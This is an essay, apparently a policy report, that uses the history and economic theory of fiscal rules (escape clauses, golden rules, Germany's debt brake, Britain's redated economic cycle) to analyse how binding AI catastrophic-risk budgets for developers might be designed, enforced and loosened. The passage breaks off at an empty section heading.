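# Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses and Debt Brakes as Precedent for Binding AI Risk Budgets

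## What a fiscal rule is, and what an AI risk budget would be

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt, spending or revenue. Governments mostly impose these limits on themselves, or agree on them with their neighbours, to borrow less than they otherwise would. They have done this for more than forty years, and have also revised, suspended and worked around the limits in that time.

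That record is relevant to a newer proposal by some researchers to set numerical limits on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Such a limit would have the same weakness as a fiscal rule, in that it would constrain people most when they had the most to gain from changing it. AI developers have only a few years' experience of limits on their own conduct, compared with decades for finance ministries.

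### Deficits, debts and four kinds of rule

A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it collects. Its debt is what it still owes from past borrowing. Economists usually divide both by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, because the same sum is a much heavier burden on a small economy than on a large one.

The ratios can move differently from the raw sums. A country with a GDP of 1,000 billion and debts of 600 billion has a debt ratio of 60%. If its GDP grows to 1,050 billion the next year, inflation included, and the government borrows another 30 billion, the debt is 630 billion and the ratio is still 60%. So a government can run a deficit every year without raising its debt ratio, if the economy grows fast enough. The ratio can also jump in a recession because GDP has shrunk, even if the government has made no new decisions.

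Fiscal rules come in four types. A *balance rule* caps the deficit. It may apply to the whole budget, the budget without interest payments, or the structural balance, which excludes one-off items and the estimated effect of the business cycle. A *debt rule* caps the debt ratio. It directly addresses people's concern about debt and is easy to explain, but interest rates and exchange rates also move the ratio, and a ceiling on total debt gives a minister little guidance about this year's budget. An *expenditure rule* caps the amount or growth of spending. Outsiders can check it fairly easily, but it doesn't stop a government from cutting taxes and borrowing the difference. A *revenue rule* sets a minimum for tax receipts, to improve collection, or a maximum, to restrain taxation.

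At the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Debt rules and balance rules are the most common. *Fiscal Rules Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of fiscal rules as correcting distorted incentives and containing pressure to overspend, "particularly in good times". Economists call this tendency to overspend deficit bias.

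The IMF team counted a rule only if its targets bind for at least three years. They dropped Nigeria from the latest edition because its government kept revising its deficit and spending targets from year to year. A target that a government resets annually is a plan rather than a rule, because a rule has to be hard for the government to reset, at least on paper.

### The parts of a rule

The numerical limit in a fiscal rule gets most of the attention, but a working rule has six parts, and a government that wants to spend or borrow more can try to loosen any of them.

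The *limit* is the number, say a deficit of 3% of GDP. The *measure* is the quantity that officials compare with the limit, including how they calculate it and what they leave out. Governments with expenditure rules sometimes leave out interest payments, pensions or unemployment benefits, and the most common omission is public investment. Each omission may be sensible, but it also lets the government spend more under the same limit.

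An *escape clause* suspends or relaxes the rule in stated exceptional circumstances, such as war, natural disaster or a severe recession. A carefully written clause specifies who may invoke it, what must have happened first, how long the suspension lasts and what the government must do afterwards. The suspension lasts one year in Austria and two in Colombia. More than two-thirds of fiscal rules now have an escape clause, but Alonso and colleagues found that many of these clauses do not require the government to publish a plan for returning to the limit.

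A *correction mechanism* sets out what a government must do after it exceeds the limit. Some mechanisms only require it to get back under the limit. Others, including those of Switzerland and Germany, also require it to make up for the accumulated excess. If a government overshoots by 1% of GDP for three years, it keeps the extra 3% under the first kind but must pay it back under the second. About 40% of countries with fiscal rules had some kind of correction mechanism in 2024, up from 4% in 2000.

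The *monitor* checks the figures. In many countries this is a fiscal council, a non-partisan public body that examines budget forecasts and compliance. Fewer than 40% of countries with rules have a council that monitors them. In the others, another body or the finance ministry itself does the monitoring, or no one is assigned the job.

The last part is the *power to amend*, meaning who can change the rule and how hard it is to change. Germany's rule is in its constitution, Brazil's is in a fiscal responsibility law, and Australia's is a political commitment with no legal basis. A constitutional rule is harder to tamper with, but also harder to repair when circumstances change. The power to amend is easy to overlook. Alonso and colleagues built the IMF's index of how strong each country's rules are, modelled on the European Commission's. The Commission scores how much room a government has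 to set or revise its own targets, but the IMF's data had no matching variable. The IMF index therefore gives points for a rule's legal basis but none for how hard its targets are to change.

*Loosening*, in what follows, means any change that lets more through a limit, whether by revision, suspension, exemption or re-measurement.

### From thresholds to a budget

An AI risk budget would cap the total probability of AI-caused catastrophe that developers may create over a stated period, and divide that total among years and developers. People can easily confuse it with two other devices, one of which is already widely used.

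Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, currently use *capability thresholds*. Their published policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, set out which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for instance, defines its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to scenarios that could end in catastrophe. A framework summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) has three levels, at which the developer releases the model, does not release it, or stops developing it. The developer tests what the model can do to determine which level applies, without using a probability. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds but are a less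 direct measure of risk.

A *risk threshold* is stated as a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made the fullest early case for using them on AI, borrowing the idea from older industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, the paper suggested a rule that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

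They saw several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that has written down the acceptable risk in advance will find it harder to justify accepting more, and has to act on its risk estimates. They also noted that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and that a threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds and to inform decisions, but not to determine those decisions. A binding budget would determine decisions, so, unlike an advisory threshold, it needs a safeguard against companies underestimating the risk.

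*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and recommends that regulators set it through a democratic process. Its example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is close to a budget, but the limit resets each year. If the risk is 10% every year for ten years, the chance of such damage happening at least once is about 65%, even though no single year exceeds the limit.

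Limits on single models have the same gap. Suppose a regulator allowed each new model a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five developers each released four models a year. After ten years there would be 200 models and a total risk of about 2%, with every model inside its limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a worse version, in which many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. That baseline is often a competitor's model or their own previous one. As these baselines gradually rise, total risk can grow substantially without any developer noticing a breach. The review lists the accumulation of risk across the industry as an open problem.

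The phrase "risk budget" already has other uses. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) assigns one to a single deployed system and divides it among the system's data, hardware and model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world*, is closer to the sense used here. It proposes giving every person alive in 2016 an existential risk allowance of 10<sup>-15</sup> and forbidding anyone to build an intelligent system without an allowance. With a population of roughly 7.4 billion, the world total would be about seven in a million. Someone complained that such probabilities are very hard to measure, and the reply in the discussion was that upper bounds would be enough.

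### Whether anyone has one

Developers' published policies do not come near this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. None stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none documented a process for choosing one. Some specified a severity but no probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. The Future of Life Institute found one framework with quantitative thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but they apply to how the model answers questions, not to the chance of harm.

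The scores cover written commitments. A company could in principle hold itself to stricter limits in private, but that would not help outsiders much. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit risk tolerance gives the public a reference point for seeing when a developer weakens its standards. Without one, a developer sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses.

As far as the public record shows, governments have not set a risk budget either. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 both refer to developers' frameworks, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. As Stelling and colleagues describe them, neither law sets a quantity of risk that anyone must stay within. No cumulative budget appears to be in operation anywhere.

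### An illustrative budget

A hypothetical AI risk budget might allow a total probability of catastrophe of 1% over ten years, or 0.10 percentage points a year, shared among five developers. If they share it equally, each may add 0.02 points a year, or one chance in 5,000.

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast or a claim that 1% is acceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such figures mean very little. If the essay is right, no monitor could tell whether a developer had used 0.02 points or 0.2, and the measure would be the weakest part of the budget. This is a serious objection, but public finance has a similar problem, since governments have also written rules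 around quantities that nobody can observe.

Officials could keep the accounts of this budget by addition and subtraction, as a treasury does, because probabilities this small can be added with little error. Ten years at 0.10% each sum to 1%. The exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or 0.9955%, if each year's risk assumes that no catastrophe has happened yet. Addition fails for large probabilities. Ten years at 10% each sum to 100%, but the true figure is the 65% given above.

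Suppose that in the fourth year one of the five developers finishes a model that would earn it a lot of money, and the best estimate is that releasing it would use 0.05 points, or two and a half years of the developer's share. The developer could hold the model back until it had made it safer. It could also argue that 1% was always too strict, that the estimate is too pessimistic, that a model which helps defend against attacks should not count, or that a foreign rival's progress amounts to an emergency. Some of these arguments might be correct. Finance ministers have used the fiscal version of each, often successfully. Two-thirds of countries have revised their fiscal rules since the pandemic. What would keep developers, and the governments that answer for the limit, from loosening it?

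## Why shared limits are overspent: the theory behind fiscal rules

Economists have several explanations for why governments borrow more than they planned. Some apply even to a wise government whose citizens all want the same thing, and others depend on politicians having different interests from the public. The right remedy depends on the explanation, so it matters which ones fit AI developers.

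### Plans that stop being best

A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is best today but will no longer be best when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government's plans can be time-inconsistent even when it fully understands the effects of its policies.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody lived there, and if people believed it would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But once houses are there, it makes sense to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that living on the plain is worth 5 to the owners, levees cost 8 and a flood would do 20 of damage. The government is right to spend 8 to save 20 once the houses are built, but society still ends up 3 worse off than if nobody had moved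 in.

Kydland and Prescott called a policy *consistent* if it is the best choice in every period, given what people have already done and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. A consistent policy usually falls short of the best plan, because people's choices today depend on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Once those choices have been made, the government has no reason to consider its influence on them. A consistent policy matches the best plan only if people's earlier choices don't respond to later policy, or if their response makes no difference to society.

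The government in the example considers the whole future each time it decides, so the problem is not short-sightedness. It does not require a conflict of interest either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the surprising part was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

A similar problem could arise with an AI risk budget. Suppose a developer is considering spending billions to train a model that would exceed its allowance. Before the training, regulators would want to say that they will never permit the release. Once the money is spent and many people want to use the model, an exception may look reasonable. A developer that expects the exception will train the model. Kydland and Prescott's remedy for the flood plain was a law against building houses there. Similarly, regulators would find it easier to enforce a budget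 if developers had to show before a large training run that the model would fit within it, although the risk is harder to estimate at that stage.

### The common pool

Time inconsistency can undo a good plan even when everyone agrees on the goal. Deficit bias also has political causes, one of which is that many groups share a single treasury.

Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen analysed this *common-pool problem* in 1981 for legislators who each want public works in their own district. If there are 100 equal districts, a district gets the whole benefit of its new bridge and pays 1% of the cost. Its legislator will therefore support the bridge even if it costs far more than it is worth. Velasco applied the idea to debt in 2000. A group that spends less this year leaves more for the other groups to spend, so together they run up debts that no single group would have chosen if it alone controlled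 the treasury.

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose a release earns its developer 10 but adds a risk of catastrophe with an expected loss of 30, which five developers, including this one, share equally. The developer bears 6 of that loss and so has a net gain of 4, while the five together have a net loss of 20.

All five developers face the same payoffs, so all five release. Each earns 10 but bears 6 for each of the five releases, or 30 in total, for a net loss of 20. No developer gains by holding back alone, because it would avoid 6 but give up 10. All five would be better off under a limit that bound them all.

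A developer releases whenever its earnings exceed its own share of the cost, which in this example happens only if there are more than three developers. With only two, each would bear 15 and neither would release.

All of this assumes that a catastrophe would harm only the developers, which is unrealistic because most of the victims would be other people. The table compares the original case with one in which nine-tenths of the harm falls on outsiders.

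| | Developers bear all of the cost | Outsiders bear nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one release to its developer | 6 | 0.6 |
| Developer's net gain from its release | 4 | 9.4 |
| Net result of one release for the five developers | −20 | +7 |
| Net result for each developer if all five release | −20 | +7 |
| Net result of one release for developers and outsiders | −20 | −20 |

When outsiders bear most of the cost, the developers come out ahead even if all of them release, so a limit they negotiated among themselves would allow every release. They would want a stricter limit only if they bore more than a third of the cost. Otherwise, someone accountable to the outsiders has to set the limit.

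The table leaves out what users gain from a release. If users gained more than 20, the release would be worth making despite the risk, and a good limit would have to allow it. Writing such a limit requires a way to tell valuable releases from the rest, a problem that fiscal theorists have studied in detail.

### Losing office, and losing the lead

The other main explanation of deficit bias is political turnover. Taxpayers must eventually pay the interest on new debt, but other politicians may be in office by then. The Cleveland Fed's *Time-Consistent Rules in Monetary and Fiscal Policy* calls this a free lunch for the government of the day.

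Two well-known models show how the prospect of losing office can lead a government to borrow more. In Persson and Svensson (1989), a conservative government that expects a free-spending successor borrows more than it otherwise would, because the debt will force the successor to spend less. In Alesina and Tabellini (1990), parties disagree about what to spend money on, so a party that may lose the next election would rather borrow for its own priorities now than leave the money for its opponents. It borrows more if the parties are further apart and if it is less likely to return to office. *Rising Government Debt* (Yared 2019) lists growing polarisation and electoral uncertainty, along with ageing populations, among the political explanations for the long rise of debt in advanced economies.

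For an AI developer, the equivalent of losing office is being overtaken by a rival. Suppose a developer can release a model now and earn 10, or spend a year making it safer and then earn 12. If no rival could overtake it, it would wait. But if there is a 30% chance that a rival will take the market during that year, waiting is worth 8.4 on average, so the developer releases now. It will release now whenever the chance of being overtaken is greater than one in six.

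AI developers could face an incentive like the conservative government's. If regulators set a single risk budget for the whole industry and let developers draw on it in order of release, each developer would have a reason to use it up before its rivals could. Dividing the budget into separate allowances would remove that reason, but developers would still fear losing the market.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race of this kind. Developers can work safely, which is slower and has a cost, or unsafely, which is *s* times faster but may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. They tend to copy whoever is doing best. In a short race between two developers, the pair does better by working safely if the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*, but they settle on safe work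 only if it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). So if working unsafely doubles their speed, they will do it against their joint interest whenever the probability of disaster is between 50% and about 83%.

These probabilities are very high because, in the model, a disaster takes away the risk-taker's winnings but harms no one else. If a disaster also harmed bystanders, safe work would be better for society at much lower probabilities, but developers would have no more reason to choose it than before.

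### Commitment against flexibility

A strict limit can curb overspending, but some years call for more spending. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how strict a limit should be. Their main example is a person who saves too little, but they show that the same mathematics applies to a government that values spending more than its citizens do.

The government in this version divides its money between the present and the future. Before it decides, it learns θ, the urgency of this year's needs, which averages 1. Citizens want the government to maximise θ*U* + *W*, where *U* is the value of spending now and *W* is the value of what remains for later. The government maximises θ*U* + β*W*, where β is less than 1, so it gives the future less weight than citizens want. Economists call this *present bias*, and a lower β means a stronger bias.

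The dilemma arises because the government is biased and only it knows θ, so it can always describe an ordinary year as an emergency. If the government had no bias, citizens could let it choose how much to spend. If citizens could observe θ, they could set the right amount of spending for every level of need in advance.

Suppose β is 0.8 and θ can never be higher than 1.5. A government with a need of 1.2 then wants to spend what an unbiased one would spend at 1.5, because 1.2 divided by 0.8 is 1.5. Above 1.2, it wants to spend more than any emergency could justify. There is no point in distinguishing between such requests, so they should all get the same amount. Amador and colleagues proved that, as long as need has an upper bound, the best rule includes a spending ceiling of this kind, and that in this example the ceiling should begin to bind at a need somewhat below 1.2.

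In their model, the ceiling starts to bind at the level of need θ<sub>p</sub> where θ<sub>p</sub>/β equals the average of all needs at or above θ<sub>p</sub>. If, for illustration, needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and β is 0.8, then θ<sub>p</sub> is 1. The government chooses freely in the less urgent half of cases and gets a fixed amount in the rest, set at the right level for the average of those cases. If β falls to two-thirds, the ceiling binds three-quarters of the time. If β is one-half, it always binds, and the government has no discretion.

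A simple ceiling is the best possible rule if greater needs don't become rare too quickly. With β at 0.8, a need that is 1% greater may be at most about 6% less frequent, over the range where the government still chooses freely. Where frequencies fall faster, citizens can do better by also banning some amounts below the ceiling. Governments that would have chosen a banned amount must then spend a bit less or a bit more, and the ban is worthwhile if enough of them spend less. Many common distributions satisfy the condition, which may help justify the plain caps that governments use.

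Amador and colleagues also apply their results to people who impose costs on one another, as the developers in the common-pool example do. A developer that bears a fifth of the cost of its risks has a β of roughly 0.2. When the model has only two possible levels of need, a decision-maker with that bias should have no discretion unless the greater need is more than five times the lesser. A developer's own assurance that its release is worth the risk would therefore count for very little.

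The model overstates how well a risk budget would work, because it assumes that everyone can see how much the government spends and that only its reasons are private. An AI developer also knows more than outsiders about how much risk it is adding, and has a reason to underreport it.

### Paying to check the reasons

Private information is less of an obstacle if somebody can verify it. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) added to the model a costly audit that perfectly reveals the true need.

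They found that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The government may choose any amount up to the threshold. If the threshold is too far below what it needs, it can request an audit and then receive the amount the audit justifies. Germany's escape clause is similar. It covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a repayment plan. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a comparable arrangement for tariffs, which governments may set freely below an agreed cap but may raise above it only after verification.

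Auditing every government is never the best policy, however cheap audits are. Auditing the largest requests already deters governments with modest needs from exaggerating, because they can no longer get a large sum by claiming an emergency.

If audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only intermediate requests and let the largest through unexamined. A government with an intermediate need could then avoid an audit by asking for even more, so the unaudited amounts have to be so large that even a biased government with that need wouldn't want them. Citizens would have to stick to a rule that allowed obvious overspending, and Halac and Yared showed that this fails if citizens can change their minds after a request arrives. In that case, the threshold with an escape clause is again the best form of rule that uses audits.

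The equivalent for an AI risk budget would be an allowance that developers could use without asking, and an independent examination for anything above it. But the economic model assumes perfect audits, and nobody can yet audit the probability of a catastrophe that reliably. An examiner might be able to verify narrower claims, such as that an AI system blocks attempts to get help with a weapon, while the total risk would remain uncertain.

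### Weak penalties

The discussion so far has assumed perfect enforcement, but real governments can break their rules and accept the consequences. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) cites IMF data showing that governments comply with their rules only about half the time. In the paper's model, a government can borrow as much as it likes, and citizens can only threaten a penalty, which has a maximum size and hurts the citizens as well as the government.

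Under these conditions, the best rule has either no penalty or the largest one available. It is also looser than a perfectly enforced rule would be, since a government will ignore a limit if complying would leave it worse off than breaking it. If citizens later find a stronger penalty, they should tighten the limit at the same time.

When penalties are weak and severe emergencies are rare, the best rule may be one that the government sometimes breaks. A limit loose enough for the government to respect even in an emergency would allow too much borrowing in every ordinary year. Citizens can do better by setting a tighter limit and accepting an occasional breach, with its penalty, so a breach does not prove that a rule has failed.

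The penalties for governments that break fiscal rules are often informal. Halac and Yared cite research that found that interest rates on government debt, measured relative to a benchmark, were 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher in EU countries that broke their rules than in those that complied. A breach can also set a precedent. Chile's government broke its rule in 2009, and the next administration continued to ignore it.

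Companies should be easier to penalise than governments, because a fine on a company does much less harm to the public that imposes it. Halac and Yared note that if a penalty hurt only the government, citizens could get exactly the spending they wanted by adjusting the penalty to each breach, provided that large enough penalties were available. Current AI law doesn't provide large enough penalties. In the common-pool example, a fine would have to exceed 4 to stop the release, or 9.4 if outsiders bear most of the cost. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would deter only a developer that expected to gain less than that.

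Han and colleagues modelled penalties only for developers who promise to work safely and then break the promise. When individual and joint interests conflicted, these penalties produced more safe work in the model than punishment without pledges. They also avoided punishing risk-taking that benefits the group. But developers who make no promise remain free to take risks, and the model excludes harm to outsiders, so the result gives little support to a voluntary limit on catastrophic risk.

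### Rules and the people who can repeal them

A sceptic can reply that a rule does not bind anyone who can repeal it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives the example of laws against rescuing failing banks. Legislators can pass such a law in a calm year, but in a crisis, when the alternative looks like a depression, they will pass another to undo it, much as Congress authorised a rescue in 2008. Banks expect this and take more risk. Constitutional rules are safer only to the extent that they are hard to change. According to the Cleveland Fed, nearly all American states have balanced-budget rules in their constitutions, but in some a simple majority of voters can remove the rule.

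The objection is correct, but defenders of rules answer that a rule doesn't have to make loosening impossible. Making it slower, more public and more expensive is sometimes enough. Governments have relied on this in monetary policy, where they hand decisions to an independent central bank because they don't trust themselves to resist creating a boom before an election. A legislature can take the power back, but lenders will notice and demand higher interest. The Richmond Fed (2026) cites research from the 1990s that linked more independent central banks to lower inflation, with no worse output or employment. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since countries that strongly dislike inflation may also be more willing to make their central banks independent.

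An AI risk budget has no obvious equivalent of the bond market. Investors might even welcome a looser limit if it allowed a profitable release.

A rule can also survive without an outside enforcer if those bound by it fear the consequences of breaking it. Halac and Yared (2017), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement*, studied rules that a government obeys because it prefers compliance to the punishment for a breach. They describe the punishment as a period of overspending by later governments, so each government limits its own spending to avoid causing one.

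This could work for the five developers if they bore all the harm from their risks. Suppose that after any breach they all abandoned the limit for a year. A developer that broke it would gain 4 now and lose 20 next year, so it would comply if a loss next year mattered to it more than a fifth as much as the same loss now. But if outsiders bore nine-tenths of the harm, each developer would gain 7 from a year without the limit. The threat would then no longer deter a breach, and someone outside the industry would have to enforce the limit.

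Another way to protect a rule is to reduce the temptation to break it. Money and Banking concludes that governments will keep a promise not to rescue banks only if a bank failure would no longer be a disaster, so it recommends making banks hold much more capital. For an AI developer, the disaster is losing the market to a rival while it waits. If a limit also held back the rival, the developer would gain much less from repealing it.

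## Golden rules, 1969 to 2009: exempting investment from the limit

A fiscal rule is easier to keep if it allows the spending that a government can best defend. A *golden rule* lets a government borrow for public investment, such as roads and hospitals, but not for current spending, such as salaries and pensions. West Germany wrote one into its constitution in 1969, and Britain adopted another in 1997. Both had given theirs up by 2009.

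### Why exempt investment

One argument for the exemption is fairness. If a government pays for a bridge out of this year's taxes, today's taxpayers bear the whole cost, and people who cross it in 20 years pay nothing. Borrowing lets the government share the cost among everyone who benefits.

The other argument is political. Voters notice quickly when a government cuts everyday services but may not notice for years that it has stopped building schools, so a minister who has to meet a flat limit on the deficit will be tempted to cut investment first. *The fiscal rules and policy framework* (Chote, Emmerson and Tetlow, 2009) gives both arguments as the purpose of Britain's rule. It was written for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute that followed the rule closely.

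The fairness argument justifies borrowing only for net investment, which is new investment minus the wear on existing assets. Suppose a government's assets lose 5 in value each year and it spends 8 on new ones, so its assets grow by 3. If it borrows the full 8, its debts grow by 5 more than its assets, and later taxpayers are worse off even though all the borrowed money went into investment.

### Germany's investment rule

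West Germany's 1949 constitution allowed the federal government to borrow only in exceptional need and, as a rule, only for projects that would pay for themselves through higher revenue. The 2007 *Monthly Report* of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, notes that governments sometimes stretched the meaning of exceptional need. The 1969 version of Article 115 replaced the test for each project with a limit on total borrowing. The government could borrow as much as it planned to spend on investment that year, or more if it had to avert a disturbance of the economy's overall equilibrium.

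The definition of investment was generous. Parliament put one into law only after the Constitutional Court asked for it in 1989, and it adopted the definition that officials already used. This covered buildings and equipment, but also shares, loans, payments on government guarantees and grants to companies. A grant to a company creates an asset that belongs to the company, and the government's subsidised loans usually brought back much less than they cost. Investment was also counted gross, with no deduction for depreciation or asset sales, so a government could sell a state company, spend the proceeds on current costs and still borrow up to the full limit.

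The Bundesbank calculated the effect of this on the draft budget for 2008, which contained €24.3 billion of investment and so allowed the government to borrow that much under Article 115. Without the shares, loans, guarantee payments and grants to other bodies, just over €12 billion of investment remained. Subtracting €12.3 billion of asset sales and loan repayments left nothing to borrow against. Depreciation took away about another €5 billion, so the government would have needed a surplus of that size to stop its net assets from shrinking.

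Governments often exceeded even this limit. *A Concept for a New Budget Rule for Germany*, by three finance ministry officials (Baumann, Dönnebrink and Kastrop, 2008), found that federal borrowing had exceeded gross investment in almost half of the years since 1970. Nobody had precisely defined the "disturbance of the equilibrium" that justified an exception, and a government that borrowed more in bad years had no duty to save in good ones. The federal government invoked the exception four times between 2002 and 2004.

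In 2004 parliament authorised €43.5 billion of borrowing against €24.6 billion of investment. Opposition members challenged the budget in court and lost, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Action of CDS/CSU and FDP against Federal Budget 2004 unsuccessful* (2007). The judges accepted parliament's view that the economy was in disequilibrium, but wrote that the rule "has not proved effective" and that repairing it was up to legislators with the power to amend the constitution. The three dissenting judges wanted the limit to count only net investment.

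A ruling against the government would have come too late to stop the borrowing. Governments could also avoid invoking the exception. The limit applied to the budget that parliament adopted, not to what the government later borrowed. In 2005 the government covered a shortfall with about €9 billion of unused borrowing permissions from earlier years, some of which it had obtained by invoking the exception in 2004. Article 115 also exempted special funds, which had their own authority to borrow. One of these funds, which took over the debts of the agency that had privatised East Germany's state companies, owed more than €100 billion.

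Public debt at all levels of German government rose from 17.5% of GDP in 1970 to 65% in 2007. The federal rule cannot explain the whole increase, since reunification was expensive and the states had their own budgets and borrowing rules. But if the borrowing had paid for lasting assets, public assets should have risen with the debt. The Bundesbank found that they had not, and that the government's net assets had fallen almost continuously relative to GDP.

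The legal scholar Hermann Pünder concludes that politicians had misused the golden rule for decades (*Objects and Procedures of Budgetary Planning and Limits to Borrowing (“Debt Brake”)*). In 2009 parliament replaced it with a debt brake. According to a summary by the Bundestag, the lower house, the new rule limits federal borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year, after adjusting for the business cycle, and does not exempt investment.

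### Britain and the redated cycle

Gordon Brown, who became Britain's finance minister in 1997, chose a rule that avoided some of these faults. It was based on net investment, and a separate ceiling limited public debt to 40% of GDP. The government had to cover its current spending from revenue on average over an economic cycle, so it could borrow in weak years only if it ran surpluses in strong ones.

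The Treasury itself decided when each economic cycle began and ended. It estimated the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can produce sustainably, and dated the start of each cycle to when the gap turned from negative to positive. A small revision to old data could therefore move the start of a cycle by years.

This became important because tax revenue kept falling short of the Treasury's forecasts. In March 2005 the Treasury still dated the cycle from 1999–2000, and Brown was close to missing his target. In July it announced that the economy had been slightly stronger in 1999 than earlier data showed, so the cycle had begun in 1997–98. *Bending the rules?* (Emmerson, 2005) calculated that the two extra years added surpluses worth £12.5 billion. Brown could now run a current deficit of £21.7 billion in 2005–06 without breaking the rule, compared with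 £9 billion under the old dates (Chote, 2005, *Is Brown dropping the ball?*), even though no tax or spending plan had changed.

The table shows how much depended on the dates. The 2005 figures come from Frayne's *Meeting the fiscal rules?* (2005), which used Treasury forecasts. The 2007 figures come from Public Finance's *Brown meets golden rule after re-dating cycle* (2007), which quotes an IFS economist.

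| Year of estimate | Dates of the cycle | Total current surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1999–2000 to 2005–06 | −£2.4 billion |
| 2005 | 1997–98 to 2005–06 | +£10.3 billion |
| 2005 | 1997–98 to 2008–09 | +£12.3 billion |
| 2007 | 1999–2000 to 2006–07 | −£3.5 billion |
| 2007 | 1997–98 to 2006–07 | almost +£10 billion |

The new start date was defensible. Emmerson thought it looked reasonable, and Chote and his co-authors later found that the government would also have met the rule over a cycle from 1999–2000 to 2005–06. But Brown made the change just when he seemed to need it, though Chote said in 2005 that the case for it was not much stronger than in the previous three or four years. Brown asked the National Audit Office to check the new date, but his press officers would not tell The Independent whether the Treasury would change its mind if the auditors disagreed. By the start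 of 2007, a Financial Times survey found that almost no independent economists still used Brown's rules to judge the public finances.

The golden rule set no limit on borrowing for investment, so only the 40% debt ceiling constrained it. Private finance let the government get around that ceiling. A company would pay for a new building, and the government would then pay the company over many years to use it. By November 2008 the government had signed contracts for assets worth £62.8 billion, of which 60% was off the public balance sheet. Counting that 60%, about £38 billion, would have added about 2.6% of GDP to official debt, which was then 36.5% of GDP. Chote and colleagues accepted that such contracts can be good value, but objected to using them to keep the headline debt figure low.

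The government suspended both rules in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Chote and colleagues thought this was sensible, and that keeping them would have been unwise even if the public finances had been as healthy as Brown forecast in 2002. The golden rule also has a better record than its reputation suggests. The current budget was in slight surplus on average from 1997 to 2007, partly because Brown inherited tight budgets, whereas the two previous cycles had average deficits of more than £26 billion a year in 2008–09 terms. Chancellors have changed their fiscal targets frequently since 2008, according to the Economics Observatory's *What are fiscal rules and how have they worked in the UK?*.

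### Wider categories and displaced spending

An exempt category tends to widen, because its boundary is hard to defend. Germany's exemption began in 1949 with projects that would pay for themselves and eventually covered grants and loans that left the government with little or nothing. Baumann and colleagues feared that counting education as investment would "open the floodgates" to health, childcare and security. Such requests are hard to refuse because some of them are justified. Research may benefit later taxpayers more than a road does, and the IFS's *Planning the public finances* (2004) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell which spending benefits them. Germany's 2025 exemptions were for defence and infrastructure. Britain instead loosened its rule through how it dated the economic cycle and its use of private finance.

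Exempt borrowing can also fund investment that would have happened anyway. Suppose a government would have spent 20 of tax revenue on investment. Under a golden rule, it can borrow the 20 instead and spend the tax revenue on something else. It has obeyed the rule, but its debt is 20 higher and it has built nothing extra.

Baumann and colleagues found a clear downward trend in German federal investment after reunification, partly because investment is the easiest spending to cut. By 2008 public investment was only 1½% of GDP, among the lowest shares in the EU, according to the Bundesbank's *International comparison of government investment* (2009). Investment might have fallen further under a flat limit, so this does not prove displacement. But the exemption clearly did not stop governments from cutting investment, and preventing such cuts was half of the argument for it.

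### Exempting AI systems that reduce risk

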